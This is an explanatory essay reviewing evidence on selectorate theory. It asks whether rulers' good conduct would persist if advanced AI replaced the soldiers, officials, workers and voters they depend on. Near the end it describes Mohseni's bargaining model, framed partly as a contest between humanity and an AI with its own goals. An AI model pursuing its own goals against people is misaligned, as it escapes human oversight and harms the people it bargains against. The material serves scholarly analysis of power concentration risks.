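Of the 70 estimates that Clarke and Stone re-ran, 28 were no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily account for them. Another five were significant but in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. The other 37 still supported the theory, though often with much smaller effects. Residualization had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70.

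The results for health and education held up best. Seven of ten health measures and three of four education measures remained significant. The results for doctors, measles immunisation, trade and investment were all at least as strong as before.

The results that the book presents as most important held up less well. It treats civil liberties, political rights, transparency and peace as core public goods because nearly everybody wants them. The effect of coalition size on civil liberties disappeared, and its effects on political rights and transparency shrank a great deal. In two of three regressions, coalition size no longer had a significant effect on war, and in the third, larger coalitions were associated with more war.

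Even the surviving result for political rights is hard to interpret. The ratings come from Freedom House, an American organisation, and many researchers use them as a measure of democracy. A country gets a higher W for having contested elections and competing parties, so a better rating for political rights is unsurprising. Life expectancy is a more useful test because it is not part of W.

Poor measurement might also explain the failures. To check, Clarke and Stone borrowed a measure from the political scientist Bingham Powell, who had recorded what share of the electorate voted for the parties that then formed the government. His data cover twenty countries between 1967 and 1994. Of 32 regressions with this measure in place of W/S, two supported the theory, ten contradicted it, 17 gave no significant result, and three had too little data.

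Powell's measure has problems as a test of the theory, so the result is less damning than it looks. It counts the votes that governments received, not the smaller number they may have needed. The countries are also all democracies, so the test includes no small coalitions, and the model's predictions become unreliable once a coalition exceeds about half the selectorate. The result is a reason to doubt that the theory explains differences among democracies, but it has little bearing on whether the theory explains how a parliamentary government differs from a junta.

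### The authors' reply

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), who developed the theory, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory*. They accepted the criticism of residualization but not the conclusion. They ran new tests without it on 31 public and private goods, controlling for elements of democracy other than coalition size (W). Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of the 31. For 25 of them, it explained more of the variation between countries than the other elements of democracy did.

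The two sides got different results partly because they asked different questions. Clarke and Stone controlled for a democracy score that already contains most of the components of W. Their estimate therefore measures only what W adds after accounting for how democratic a country is overall, which is a severe test. Morrow and colleagues asked whether the components of W matter more than those outside it, such as the legal limits on a chief executive that Polity's democracy score also reflects.

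Both can be right, since countries where rulers must win contested elections do provide more public goods, but the number of supporters a ruler needs may not be the reason. Contested elections come with courts, newspapers and a public that expects to be heard, and no regression on these scores can fully separate their effects. A count of significant results also doesn't show how large the effects are, and effect size was half of Clarke and Stone's complaint.

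These tests therefore leave open the first step of the argument about AI, that rulers' conduct tracks their dependence on supporters.

### Better measures

Other researchers doubted the measures. Kennedy (2009), in *Survival and Accountability*, re-examined whether W or W/S predicts how long leaders stay in office. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* argues that errors in measuring W and S undermine the book's findings, including its central claims about rulers' survival, and calls the theory a blunt instrument for understanding authoritarian rule. This is a serious problem for applying the theory to rulers with few supporters. The scale for W has only five steps, and those below the top mostly separate kinds of autocracy, with no evidence that the coalitions differ in size by corresponding amounts.

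Bormann and colleagues proposed measuring the selectorate (S) and the winning coalition (W) by the political status of ethnic groups. S is the share of the population outside groups that face political discrimination, and W is the share belonging to groups represented in the executive. Suppose one group with 60% of the population runs the government, a second group with 25% is out of power but free to compete for it, and the state discriminates against a third group with 15%. Then W is 0.60, S is 0.85, and W/S is about 0.71.

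This measure produces continuous values, and W can never exceed S. But it assumes that a government depends on everyone in the groups it represents, so a dictator from the majority group would have W = 0.60 even if he needed only a few officers.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built a replacement for the original W, using country experts' detailed ratings of political institutions from the V-Dem project. They used statistical tests to compare how well the new measure and eight widely used measures of regime type fitted data on 30 measures of government policy. The new measure generally fitted best, including when they looked only at democracies or only at non-democracies.

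The comparison within non-democracies is the most relevant here, because it cannot simply reflect the gap between democracies and everyone else. It suggests that coalition size helps explain why some autocracies govern better than others. Still, coalition size could predict policy better than rival measures do without causing it. The experts who rate a country's institutions also know how its government treats people, which may influence their ratings.

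*The Accountability Effects of Political Institutions and Capitalism on Interstate Conflict* starts from the idea that leaders who answer to others should pick fights they expect to win, and so should start fewer international disputes as their power advantage over an opponent shrinks. Some researchers had argued that capitalism has this effect because leaders in market economies depend on the public for revenue. The study found no such pattern for capitalism, but it found robust support for selectorate theory's prediction about large coalitions. If this held more widely, needing people's taxes would restrain a ruler less than needing their political support. But starting disputes is only one kind of conduct, and taxpayers may care more about what happens at home.

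### Experiments with small groups

Countries with large coalitions also differ from other countries in history, wealth and much else. In a laboratory, a researcher can put similar people under different rules and see what their leaders do.

Bausch (2014), in *An Experimental Test of Selectorate Theory*, studied small groups that had leaders and came into conflict with one another. According to a summary of the project on Grantome, a database of research grants, the leader of a democratic group needed a majority of votes to win a bonus, while the leader of an autocratic group needed the support of just one other player. The sessions were planned for New York University's laboratory for experimental social science.

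Leaders could invest in public goods for the whole group, give private goods to particular members or keep resources for themselves. As the theory predicts, democratic leaders invested more in public goods than autocratic leaders did. Citizens earned more on average in democratic groups, while leaders earned more in autocratic ones.

Bausch also tested whether democracies fight better. Group members had private information that could help their group organise for a conflict. In a democratic group, they had a reason to share it, because the leader would have to spend the winnings on everyone. Members left out of an autocrat's coalition would gain nothing by helping. Democratic groups that could communicate organised somewhat more efficiently, but they did not win a larger share of their conflicts.

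In a second experiment, *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (Bausch, 2015) tracked how leaders built their coalitions over several rounds. Each leader played a game against another group, divided the winnings and then stood for re-selection. Leaders with small coalitions gave private goods to particular people, and their past supporters got more in later rounds than others did. Supporting a leader who needed a large coalition brought no such advantage. Leaders with small coalitions also took more for themselves over time, which suggests that they were narrowing their coalitions once they felt secure.

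These experiments are the best evidence so far for the first step of the argument against relying on records. The people who became autocrats had no special history of cruelty or greed and inherited no tradition of bad government. They treated others worse because the rules allowed it. Their behaviour over several rounds also gives a small reason to distrust track records, since anyone judging by a leader's first division of the winnings would have expected the later ones to be more generous than they were.

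But the players were dividing modest sums in a game, where keeping the money is acceptable. A real ruler deciding whether to fund hospitals may feel obligations that the game leaves out, and may also have much more to gain by ignoring them.

A later experiment, Bausch's *Democracy and War Effort* (2017), went against expectations. Leaders could choose between a conflict and a negotiated settlement. Democratic leaders chose conflict more often than autocratic leaders but did not commit more resources to it overall. Once a war had begun, they were less willing to settle, and they put more effort into the final round. In the earlier experiments, needing more supporters made leaders more generous within their groups, but here it did not make them more peaceful towards others.

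Elections can also produce good conduct by choosing good people. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon had groups elect a leader who decided how much everyone would contribute to a public good. An elected leader could have contributed nothing while making everyone else pay, but the groups ended up contributing fully. The authors attribute this mainly to voters, who elected people inclined to help others and replaced leaders who did not deliver. In some groups, however, a bare majority exploited the other players.

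The two mechanisms have opposite implications for a ruler who gains advanced AI. Suppose two mayors have the same record of keeping the streets clean. One does it only to be re-elected, and may stop if she no longer needs votes. The other was elected because she had cleaned the streets for years without pay, and she may well carry on. The experiment gives some support to the second, more hopeful reading, but it also involved removal from office, and voters in a small group can judge one another's generosity more easily than a nation can judge a candidate's.

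### From different countries to one ruler

Even a perfect comparison of countries would not show what a particular ruler would do with a smaller coalition, because countries differ in more than coalition size. If Denmark's prime minister stopped needing voters tomorrow, only the prime minister's incentives would change at first. Denmark would still have its hospitals, trained doctors and literate population. It would also have the same prime minister, who rose through elections and may be a different sort of person from an officer who rose through a coup. A comparison of Denmark with a military dictatorship would reflect all of these differences as well as the difference in incentives.

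The gap could therefore exaggerate how much worse a democratic ruler would become. It could also understate the change, because a ruler who has just escaped control might have to suppress people who are used to having a say, which an established dictator no longer needs to do.

Rulers also help determine how many supporters they need. Smith (2023) describes a theory in which leaders widen their coalitions when they mainly fear a popular revolt and shrink them when they mainly fear a coup. Failing health can make either threat worse. If a frightened ruler both shrinks his coalition and cuts spending on schools, the two will be correlated even if neither caused the other.

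The 2003 book contained one regression on changes within countries, and part of its result held after the correction. Clarke and Stone confirmed that moving from a democratic to an undemocratic system was associated with lower economic growth, while moving the other way made no clear difference. From the coefficients in their 2006 draft, a fall from the top of the W scale to the bottom within two years was associated with growth about three percentage points lower. But a sudden loss of democracy usually involves turmoil that could hurt growth whatever the new ruler's policy, and Clarke and Stone note that the theory makes no prediction about the effects of regime change. The section "Rulers and officials whose dependence changed" covers cases where one can follow the same ruler.

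A ruler with transformative AI might also need far fewer people than anyone in these studies did. Bausch's autocrats each needed one other player. In the country data, only a military government can score zero on W, and it still needs soldiers.

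## What else may explain how rulers behave

The comparisons of countries and the laboratory experiments don't rule out causes of a ruler's conduct other than the number of supporters it needs. Some critics of selectorate theory think it matters more who the supporters are, or whether they can punish the ruler. Others point to the ruler's own beliefs and abilities. These explanations lead to different predictions about whether a ruler would keep behaving well once it no longer needed other people.

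### Supporters with their own outlook and power

In the basic selectorate model, supporters are interchangeable. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) that a dictator's readiness to fight depends on whether his colleagues can remove him, and on whether they are soldiers. She calls a regime a *machine* if other civilians can remove a civilian leader, as in the Soviet Union under Khrushchev, and a *junta* if other officers can remove an officer, as in Argentina in the early 1980s. A dictator whom hardly anyone can remove is a *boss* if he has a civilian background, like Saddam Hussein, and a *strongman* if he has a military one.

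Weeks tested the idea more fully in a 2014 book, *Dictators at War and Peace*, which Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016) discussed in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*. Bosses and strongmen were significantly more likely than democracies to start military disputes with other countries, but machines were not. Bosses and strongmen also lost more of their wars, yet were far more likely to stay in office after losing. Juntas started more disputes than machines, which Weeks attributes to officers being more willing than civilians to use force.

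The result for machines fits poorly with a theory about coalition size, because a machine's leader answers to a small group of officials. Selectorate theorists can answer that these officials have few rivals for their places, so the leader must give them more to keep them loyal. That could explain why machines differ from bosses, but not why they differ from juntas, whose members also have few rivals.

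One reviewer, Alex Weisiger, suggested that communist ideology might explain some of Weeks's findings, and noted that the Persian Gulf monarchies did not fit easily into any of her types. Another, Alexander Downes, pointed out that a civilian leader may have to satisfy generals who want a war, citing imperial Japan, Germany under Wilhelm II and Nasser's Egypt. In such countries, depending on the generals makes a ruler more aggressive, and a ruler who no longer needed them might behave better.

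Weeks generally classifies China after 1976 as a machine, and Dan Reiter concluded from this that present-day China should be unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. That conclusion assumes the leader's colleagues can remove the leader. If AI let the leader govern without them, China's earlier caution would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave.

The leader might still not behave like Saddam Hussein. Weeks argues that dictatorships without an effective check tend to select people who are more willing to use force. The gap between bosses and machines therefore reflects both who reaches power and how constrained they are once there, and only the constraints would change at once.

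### Small coalitions that provided public goods

Several East Asian dictatorships grew rich while educating their people and improving their health, though selectorate theory predicts that rulers with small coalitions will neglect both. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012) compares Taiwan, South Korea, China, Vietnam and North Korea. Each had a small coalition during the periods of dictatorship the paper covers. Taiwan and South Korea invested in schools and healthcare and grew quickly with little increase in inequality, while North Korea eventually suffered famine. China changed its economic policies after 1978, but its coalition hardly changed in size. The Communist Party's top committee did not grow from seven members to nine until 2002.

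Hanson and Gallagher explain this by differences in who belonged to the coalitions. Land reform had broken the power of the traditional elites in South Korea and Taiwan, and the rulers there could not ignore private businesses, which needed a stable economy and educated workers to export. In China, Deng Xiaoping won over provincial officials by giving them a stake in economic reform, and the party began judging local officials mainly on growth and foreign investment. Vietnam's reformers split up provinces so that more reformers would sit on the party's central committee.

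The comparison covers only five countries, too few to rule out other causes, and it relies on the assumption that their coalitions were about the same size, because coalition size is hard to measure. Foreign threats and scarce natural resources gave all of these governments strong reasons to industrialise. North Korea's economy also kept pace with South Korea's until the late 1970s, so an earlier comparison would have suggested a different conclusion.

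Selectorate theorists can reply that a ruler with money to spare may choose to spend it on the public. They can also point to their model of revolution, but in that model a frightened ruler either increases both welfare and political freedom or cuts both. China did neither when state-owned firms laid off more than 30 million workers between 1997 and 2001. The authorities expanded welfare payments, and they often paid protesting workers the wages and pensions they were owed while arresting the protest leaders. Hanson and Gallagher note that Bueno de Mesquita himself, writing with George Downs in 2005, described autocracies that provide roads and schools but withhold the freedoms people need to organise.

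So the theory's account of public goods needs revising, but most of the reasons Hanson and Gallagher give for good policy still involve rulers depending on their people. These governments needed businesses and workers, and they feared unrest. AI that ran the factories and policed the streets would remove those reasons. A nationalist leader might still want a rich and powerful country, but he could have one without educating anybody. His good record would predict good conduct with advanced AI only if he also wanted his people to live well.

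### Supporters who can punish a ruler

Selectorate theory takes a country's institutions as given and works out their effects. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) describes other models that try to explain why dictators would obey institutions at all when they could close the parliament or ignore the courts.

Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) answer in *Authoritarian Power Sharing* that somebody must be able to punish a ruler who breaks the rules. They don't count it as power-sharing when a ruler simply hands out money, as in the selectorate model, because the recipients gain no means of making the ruler pay them again. Public-sector jobs in Saudi Arabia are one example of such handouts. A defence minister who controls the army is in a stronger position, as was the English Parliament after 1688, when it approved budgets for only one year at a time.

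Giving supporters this power can also help the ruler. Gehlbach and colleagues show how with a simplified version of a model by the economist Roger Myerson. Suppose a ruler faces an attack in each of two years and needs two generals to defend him. He is sure to survive an attack if both generals fight and has a 70% chance if only one does. Each general loses 9 for every year he fights. If the ruler survives both years, he gains 20 and each general gains 10. A general who fights both years would lose 18 and gain only 10, so the ruler promises each of them another 8 after the first year.

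Once the first year is over, paying both generals leaves the ruler with 20 − 16 = 4. If he cheats one of them, that general won't fight again, but the ruler can still expect 0.7 × 20 − 8 = 6. He will therefore cheat, and because the generals can foresee this, he can't count on them in the first year either. If he sets up a council where each general learns what the other received, neither will fight after he cheats one, so he pays both. The generals can believe his promise because they can punish him for breaking it.

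The council fails if the ruler becomes too strong. Suppose he has a 95% chance of surviving with only one general. Each general would then fight even if the other refused, because a 95% chance of 10 is worth 9.5, which is more than the cost of 9. Neither can credibly threaten to refuse, so the ruler can stop paying them. AI that could defend him without any generals would make him stronger still.

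People who share power can also restrain one another without a council. In another model that Gehlbach and colleagues describe, any group can expel the rest if it has more power than they do. Suppose three people have 3, 4 and 5 units of power. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two could then expel the weaker, who therefore refuses to take part. If AI raised the strongest person's power from 5 to 8, that person could expel the other two, who have 7 between them, and nobody could have foreseen this from their years of peaceful joint rule.

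Selectorate theorists have also started to deal with the threat of force. *Coups* (2025), which extends the theory, predicts that coups are most likely when the coalition is close to the size at which its members are worst off. Models of both kinds imply that a ruler's respect for a parliament or a court would carry over to its conduct with advanced AI only if those bodies could still punish it. Meng and colleagues say that a strategic ruler whom nobody can credibly punish prefers to keep both the money and control of decisions.

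### Rules that rulers believe in

A ruler may also follow rules because it thinks they are right. This is the most hopeful explanation for anyone relying on a ruler's record, but one of the hardest to test. Under Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, which governed for most of the twentieth century, each president served a single six-year term and then chose his successor. A president who believed in the rule would leave on time, and so would one who expected his colleagues to force him out. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so it leaves little evidence. Meng and colleagues accept that a rule can become a norm that people follow without threats, but say this is very hard to tell apart from obedience out of fear.

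*Legitimacy*, the belief that a ruler has the right to rule, often influences rulers because other people hold it. If soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd for a president who had cancelled an election, their belief restrains even a president who doesn't care about elections. This restraint depends on the president needing the soldiers, because aligned AI, which does what its operators intend, would not refuse.

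According to selectorate theory, rulers provide many democratic freedoms because they need the support of a large coalition. Even if a norm began that way, it could outlast the need for a large coalition. A controller of advanced AI who had spent decades in a law-abiding government might keep that government's habits. Successors who grew up after such restraints had disappeared would have less chance to acquire those habits.

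Beliefs can move rulers to act against their own security. Meng and colleagues cite research on ruling groups that believe they are culturally superior and accept destructive civil wars rather than share power. A ruler who only wanted to stay in office might have made a deal. This is evidence that convictions can survive strong pressure, but these convictions were bad. The section "How democracies have treated people they do not depend on" covers cases where governments accepted large losses to do good.

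### What happens when a leader dies

If conduct depended only on how many supporters a ruler needed, replacing one ruler with another under the same institutions would make little difference. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested whether individual leaders affect economic growth. Comparing growth under different leaders would be misleading, because a bad economy can lead to a leader's removal. They therefore studied 57 leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, assuming that the economy did not affect when they died. They excluded assassinations, which a bad economy might provoke.

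For each death, Jones and Olken compared growth in the five years before with growth in the five years after. Growth fluctuates anyway, so they compared these changes with what was normal for the countries concerned, and found that their variance was 31% higher. On average, growth neither rose nor fell, as one would expect if some successors were better and others worse. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation above average (better than about 84% of leaders) raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. When they repeated the test using dates five or six years before the deaths, they found nothing unusual.

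Leaders' effect on growth came from autocracies, where a leader one standard deviation better raised growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. In democracies, a leader's death had no detectable effect. Among autocracies, the effect was strongest where there were no political parties or no legislature. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land and faced an insurgency. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, his successor moved towards free markets and peace, and growth averaged 2.4% a year.

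These results are evidence that institutions don't explain everything, but they are compatible with selectorate theory. Rulers who need few supporters have more money to use as they like, so their own aims and abilities should matter more. Some of the effect may also come from changes in the coalition, because a new leader often brings in different people, as Deng did in China.

By the same reasoning, if AI gave a ruler still more freedom, it would matter even more who the ruler was. Yet a democratic leader's record may reveal little about that person, since another leader in the same office might have produced much the same results. Jones and Olken point out that their test would also find no effect of individual leaders if successive leaders were alike. That possibility is more reassuring, because if democracies choose similar people and voters reject the worst, some of their leaders' good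 conduct could last even if AI gave them more freedom.

Even an autocrat's economic record is hard to interpret. According to *Leader Value Added*, Jones and Olken's result shows that leaders matter in general but reveals little about any particular leader. In a related paper, *Shrinking dictators*, the economists William Easterly and Steven Pennings concluded that average growth during a leader's tenure is mostly uninformative about the leader's contribution.

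A rough calculation with Jones and Olken's figures shows why. The standard deviation of annual growth in their countries was about 6 percentage points. If that variation is luck, it gives ten-year average growth a standard deviation of about 6/√10 = 1.9 points. If the standard deviation of leaders' true contributions is 1.5 points, leaders account for 1.5²/(1.5² + 1.9²), or about 38%, of the variation in ten-year growth records, and luck accounts for the rest. Allowing for lasting differences between countries would lower the leaders' share further.

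Growth is also a poor measure of a leader's aims, because a leader may want prosperity and choose a disastrous way to pursue it. Jones and Olken therefore provide good evidence that rulers differ, but much weaker evidence about which of them would treat people well.

### Voters who stay loyal anyway

A ruler who depends on voters can weaken democracy without losing their support. Selectorate theory predicts that in a wealthy democracy, members of a large winning coalition will desert a leader who tries to shrink it, because they would lose public goods. In a master's thesis, *Reconciling Selectorate Theory with Democratic Erosion*, Sharman (2020) asks why several leaders kept their voters while weakening democracy. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary had been weakening democracy since 2010 and was still in power when Sharman wrote.

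Sharman's answer is polarization. Voters who strongly dislike the other party may keep supporting their own leader even when they object to an attack on the courts. For example, Sharman suggests that a Republican might dislike Donald Trump's rhetoric but find voting for the Democrats unacceptable. The thesis cites work by Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik as part of a growing body of evidence for this.

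Sharman tested the idea on 751 terms of office in 62 wealthy democracies, using rising corruption as one sign that a leader was eroding democracy. With no polarization, a one-point rise on a 100-point corruption scale was associated with a 15.5% higher risk of losing office through an election. This effect faded quickly as polarization increased. But the estimate was only marginally significant, and no country in the sample had zero polarization. The other measures of erosion, favouritism in public spending and income inequality, had no significant effect on election losses. At low levels of polarization, rising corruption was associated with a lower risk of leaving office in other ways, such as by resigning, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

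These mixed results give only weak support to Sharman's explanation. Sharman also offers a simpler one, which is that voters usually have to wait for an election, and a leader may have changed the rules by then. Selectorate theorists could reply that their original model already includes supporters' personal or ideological affinity with a candidate. In that model, extreme partisanship would count as a large affinity, which lets a leader keep supporters while doing less for them.

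Polarization makes some leaders' records more informative than others, though it isn't a reason to expect good conduct to carry over to advanced AI. If a leader's voters would never desert, the leader is already free of some of the pressure voters can apply, so good conduct is more likely to reflect the leader's own aims or restraint by other people.

### How much dependence has to explain

The argument about AI starts from the claim that a ruler's conduct varies with how much it depends on supporters. This could mean that dependence alone determines how any ruler behaves or, more weakly, that dependence is one of the main influences on most rulers.

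The evidence is against the strong reading. Growth changed when autocrats died, juntas behaved differently from machines, and China's policies changed far more than its coalition did. Gehlbach and colleagues point out that formal models generally assume dictators and democrats want the same things, such as power, wealth or the success of an ideology. The models show that constraints alone could produce very different conduct, but not that rulers' aims really are the same.

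Most of these critics accept something close to the weaker reading. Weeks attributes rulers' caution to the threat of removal, Hanson and Gallagher to the interests of elites and the danger of revolt, and Meng and colleagues to the ability to punish. The critics disagree with selectorate theorists about which people a ruler has to satisfy and how those people get what they want. They give more weight than the original theory did to a ruler's dependence on a few colleagues or on people outside the coalition.

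The argument about AI depends only on the weaker reading. If ten rulers have equally good records, and three of them would behave just as well without pressure, the claim about "any ruler" is false. But someone choosing one of the ten to control advanced AI would still have a 70% chance of picking a ruler who behaved well only under pressure, unless something besides the shared record identified the other three. The section "What past conduct can reveal about a ruler's aims" covers what might identify them.

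The weaker reading also doesn't apply equally to every kind of conduct. Weeks found a clear link between starting disputes and whether colleagues could remove a leader. But coalition size had no significant effect on civil liberties once Clarke and Stone corrected the earlier statistics. Someone using a ruler's record therefore has to ask what produced each part of it. A president may have avoided wars because his party would have removed him for losing one, and left newspapers alone because he believed in a free press. If he no longer needed the party, his record on newspapers would be the better guide to how he would behave.

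## Whom AI could make unnecessary to a ruler, and whom it could not

An elected president would still need votes even if AI could do every job. Voters belong to the winning coalition because a rule gives office to whoever gets enough votes, whereas a ruler needs soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers because of what they do. If machines did all the work in France, a presidential candidate would still need more than half the votes in the second round.

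But people have to enforce the voting rule. If a president loses an election and refuses to leave office, officials have to stop taking his orders, and police or soldiers may have to remove him. Automation doesn't change the voting rule, but it weakens the people whose refusal to obey makes breaking the rule risky.

Suppose a president values staying on after a lost election at 100, and going to prison after a failed attempt at −300. If there is a 40% chance that the army refuses to back him, the expected value of trying to stay is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60, so he leaves. If he replaces enough soldiers with machines to cut that chance to 10%, the expected value rises to 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = +60, so he tries to stay, even though the number of votes he needed to win is the same.

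Automation could shrink the winning coalition more directly in a military dictatorship than in a democracy, where it would first remove the obstacles to shrinking it. A military dictator's generals belong to the coalition because they command troops, so he would no longer need them if automation replaced those troops.

Elections could also continue but matter less. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes politicians who still formally make the decisions but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. If that AI does what its operators intend, voters would lose influence to whoever instructs it.

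### Soldiers and police

A ruler relies on soldiers and police to arrest opponents, guard buildings and break up crowds. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, individually or as whole units. They can also overthrow a government that harms the people they come from, or stand aside while others do. According to Forethought, coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

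To replace a ruler's soldiers, AI would have to run machines that can hold a street, search a house and distinguish a protester from someone walking home. By late 2026, armed forces were using AI to help choose targets and were buying autonomous drones, but their soldiers were still people. Cost may not be an obstacle for long. Forethought cites a rough estimate from 2025 that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run, and that mass production could bring this below $1 an hour.

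A ruler might not have to replace a whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. The share of an army that is automated is therefore a poor guide to the danger. But such coups also depended on the rest of the army staying in its barracks, and an army that was still 95% human could fight back instead. Soldiers are more likely to stay in their barracks if they think the coup has already won.

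Machines also need repairs, fuel and spare parts, and the people who provide these can refuse too. A soldier's refusal to shoot stops an order at once, but a mechanic's refusal to work has no effect until something breaks. If 2% of the working drones in a fleet broke down each week and nobody repaired them, about 82% of the fleet would still be flying after ten weeks. A mechanics' strike would probably work too slowly to stop a coup, though it would matter a great deal to a ruler who wanted to stay in power for ten years.

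### Officials

Officials carry out a ruler's decisions by issuing permits, prosecuting people, making payments and announcing election results. They can delay an order, interpret it narrowly, tell a journalist about it or resign. Electoral commissions exist partly so that their staff can refuse to announce a false result.

Even officials who obey every order limit what a ruler can do, because there are only so many of them. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff. Forethought warns that cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers fully, for example by enforcing minor laws only against political opponents. A tax office that now has the staff to audit only one company in a hundred could use AI to audit every company that gave money to the opposition and still do its usual work.

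To replace officials, AI would have to exercise judgement as well as process forms. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, use the term *artificial bureaucrats* for AI agents that could do both across a wide range of complex tasks. They contrast these agents with the AI in a US government inventory begun in 2023, which listed more than 1,000 uses in over 38 departments and agencies. Most of these uses produced data, simplified it or helped people make decisions, and none was an agent that carried out varied and complex tasks on its own.

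By late 2026, AI could do much more, and agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Governments would not necessarily hand over their work to such agents, however. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that adopted an AI system for finding fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that firms the system flagged did not exist, but the department acted on the results slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for doing so.

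Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a general case of this kind in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Much of a senior official's work is open-ended, such as a prosecutor's decision to drop a case, which can't be checked against an answer key.

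This is a good reason to expect ordinary administration to keep its human staff for some time. It is a weaker reason when a ruler wants obedient staff and will accept bad service to get them. A president who replaces an electoral commission with AI may not mind that the AI answers letters poorly. Forethought also expects wars and emergencies to shorten the testing and debate that would normally slow such a change. Slow adoption only delays the point at which a ruler stops depending on human staff, although people could use the delay to put safeguards in place.

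Replacing officials with AI could even strengthen voters. Human officials sometimes ignore or obstruct elected governments for reasons of their own, and Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI might carry out a legislature's instructions more faithfully. The benefit depends on whose instructions the AI follows, because faithful AI officials would be dangerous if they answered only to a president who wanted to close the legislature. Bullock and colleagues warn that control will naturally pass to very few people unless someone deliberately builds in a way for many people to direct these systems.

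### Workers and taxpayers

Most people have only ever given a government, or withheld from it, their work and money, but governments have needed both. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, puts taxes on employment at just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British government revenue. If British wages halved, the government would lose nearly a quarter of its revenue unless it taxed something else.

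*Gradual Disempowerment* notes that states rely on most people paying those taxes without being forced. People can also strike. Carvalho draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries accepted democracy and redistribution to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and would have stopped their factories.

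AI would have to do most paid work, including physical work, to end this dependence. It had not come close by late 2026. AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies, but unemployment in the United States was still low.

Workers can use the power they have now to stay necessary. Dorrell reports that American dockworkers struck in 2024 for a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. They did not get the ban, but they won protection against fully automated equipment. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters stopped work for nearly five months and won limits on studios' use of AI-generated scripts. Both groups bargained while employers still needed them, and a strike would not have worked at a port that already ran without dockworkers.

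A government that lost its revenue from taxing wages could tax AI companies instead. It would then depend less on millions of employees and more on a few firms, which could threaten to move abroad or stop investing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Dorrell that such a government might respond to public pressure or be swayed by other interests. "Rulers and officials whose dependence changed" covers what happened when governments got money from oil and other windfalls.

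Taxing the owners of AI may also be hard. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, pays workers and buys food and clothes, and the government taxes each of these transactions. If the factory instead made robots that grew the family's food and ran its household, there would be no sales or wages to tax. The family would need hardly anyone else, while the government would be short of money. AI could make some private owners independent of other people before it made the state so.

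### Watching people and persuading them

A police state once needed huge numbers of informers and clerks. People could refuse to inform on their neighbours, and nobody could read all the files. To replace these informers and clerks, AI has to recognise faces, follow messages and pick out the few people who are organising opposition, and it could already do this well by 2026. The Carnegie Endowment counted at least 75 countries using AI for surveillance in 2019.

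Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology in response to unrest, and that these purchases helped suppress further unrest. China has also exported the technology to many other countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

Surveillance is more advanced than the automation of soldiers, but it cannot replace soldiers. A camera can identify the organiser of a strike, but somebody still has to make the arrest. If the police sympathise with the strikers, even a ruler with perfect information can't act on it. Surveillance is most dangerous when a ruler has few loyal forces, because it lets them act before a crowd gathers. A hundred officers who could not disperse a crowd of 50,000 could still arrest the ten people planning the march.

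Rulers also need people to speak for them, such as party workers, journalists, teachers and priests. These people can stay silent or say something different. In a UK government study, AI models were more persuasive in ordinary chats than expert human persuaders, so AI could already do part of this work by 2026.

Persuasion differs from the other roles because a ruler who uses AI to persuade voters still needs their support. Replacing party workers with AI would therefore leave W unchanged, but it might let the ruler keep voters' support while doing less for them. Rivals could use the same tools, which might cancel out much of the effect, so Forethought is concerned with a leader who has exclusive access to the best systems.

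### Being needed may not be enough

People can be necessary to a ruler and still have little power over it. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) shows why with a mathematical model of bargaining, mainly between humanity and an AI with its own goals. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it, so one can also read the model as a bargain between that controller and everyone else.

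The two parties divide a fixed stock of resources. Let θ be the fraction of full output that the controller could produce without anyone's cooperation, and let γ be the loss that other people could inflict if bargaining failed, also as a fraction of full output. A controller who cares nothing for other people will give them less than

1 − θ + γ

of the resources, because beyond that point it would do better without a deal. People end up better off than before AI only if they get more than the share they need to match their old standard of living.

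AI reduces that share because people can do more with what they have. In Mohseni's example formula, if AI makes resources five times as productive in their hands, people need a fifth of the total. The table shows when the controller would have a selfish reason to give them that much.

| What the controller could produce alone (θ) | Loss others could inflict (γ) | Upper limit on what it would give | Could people get the 20% they need? |
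|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | Yes |
| 90% | 0 | 10% | No |
| 90% | 15% | 25% | Yes |
| 100% | 15% | 15% | No |

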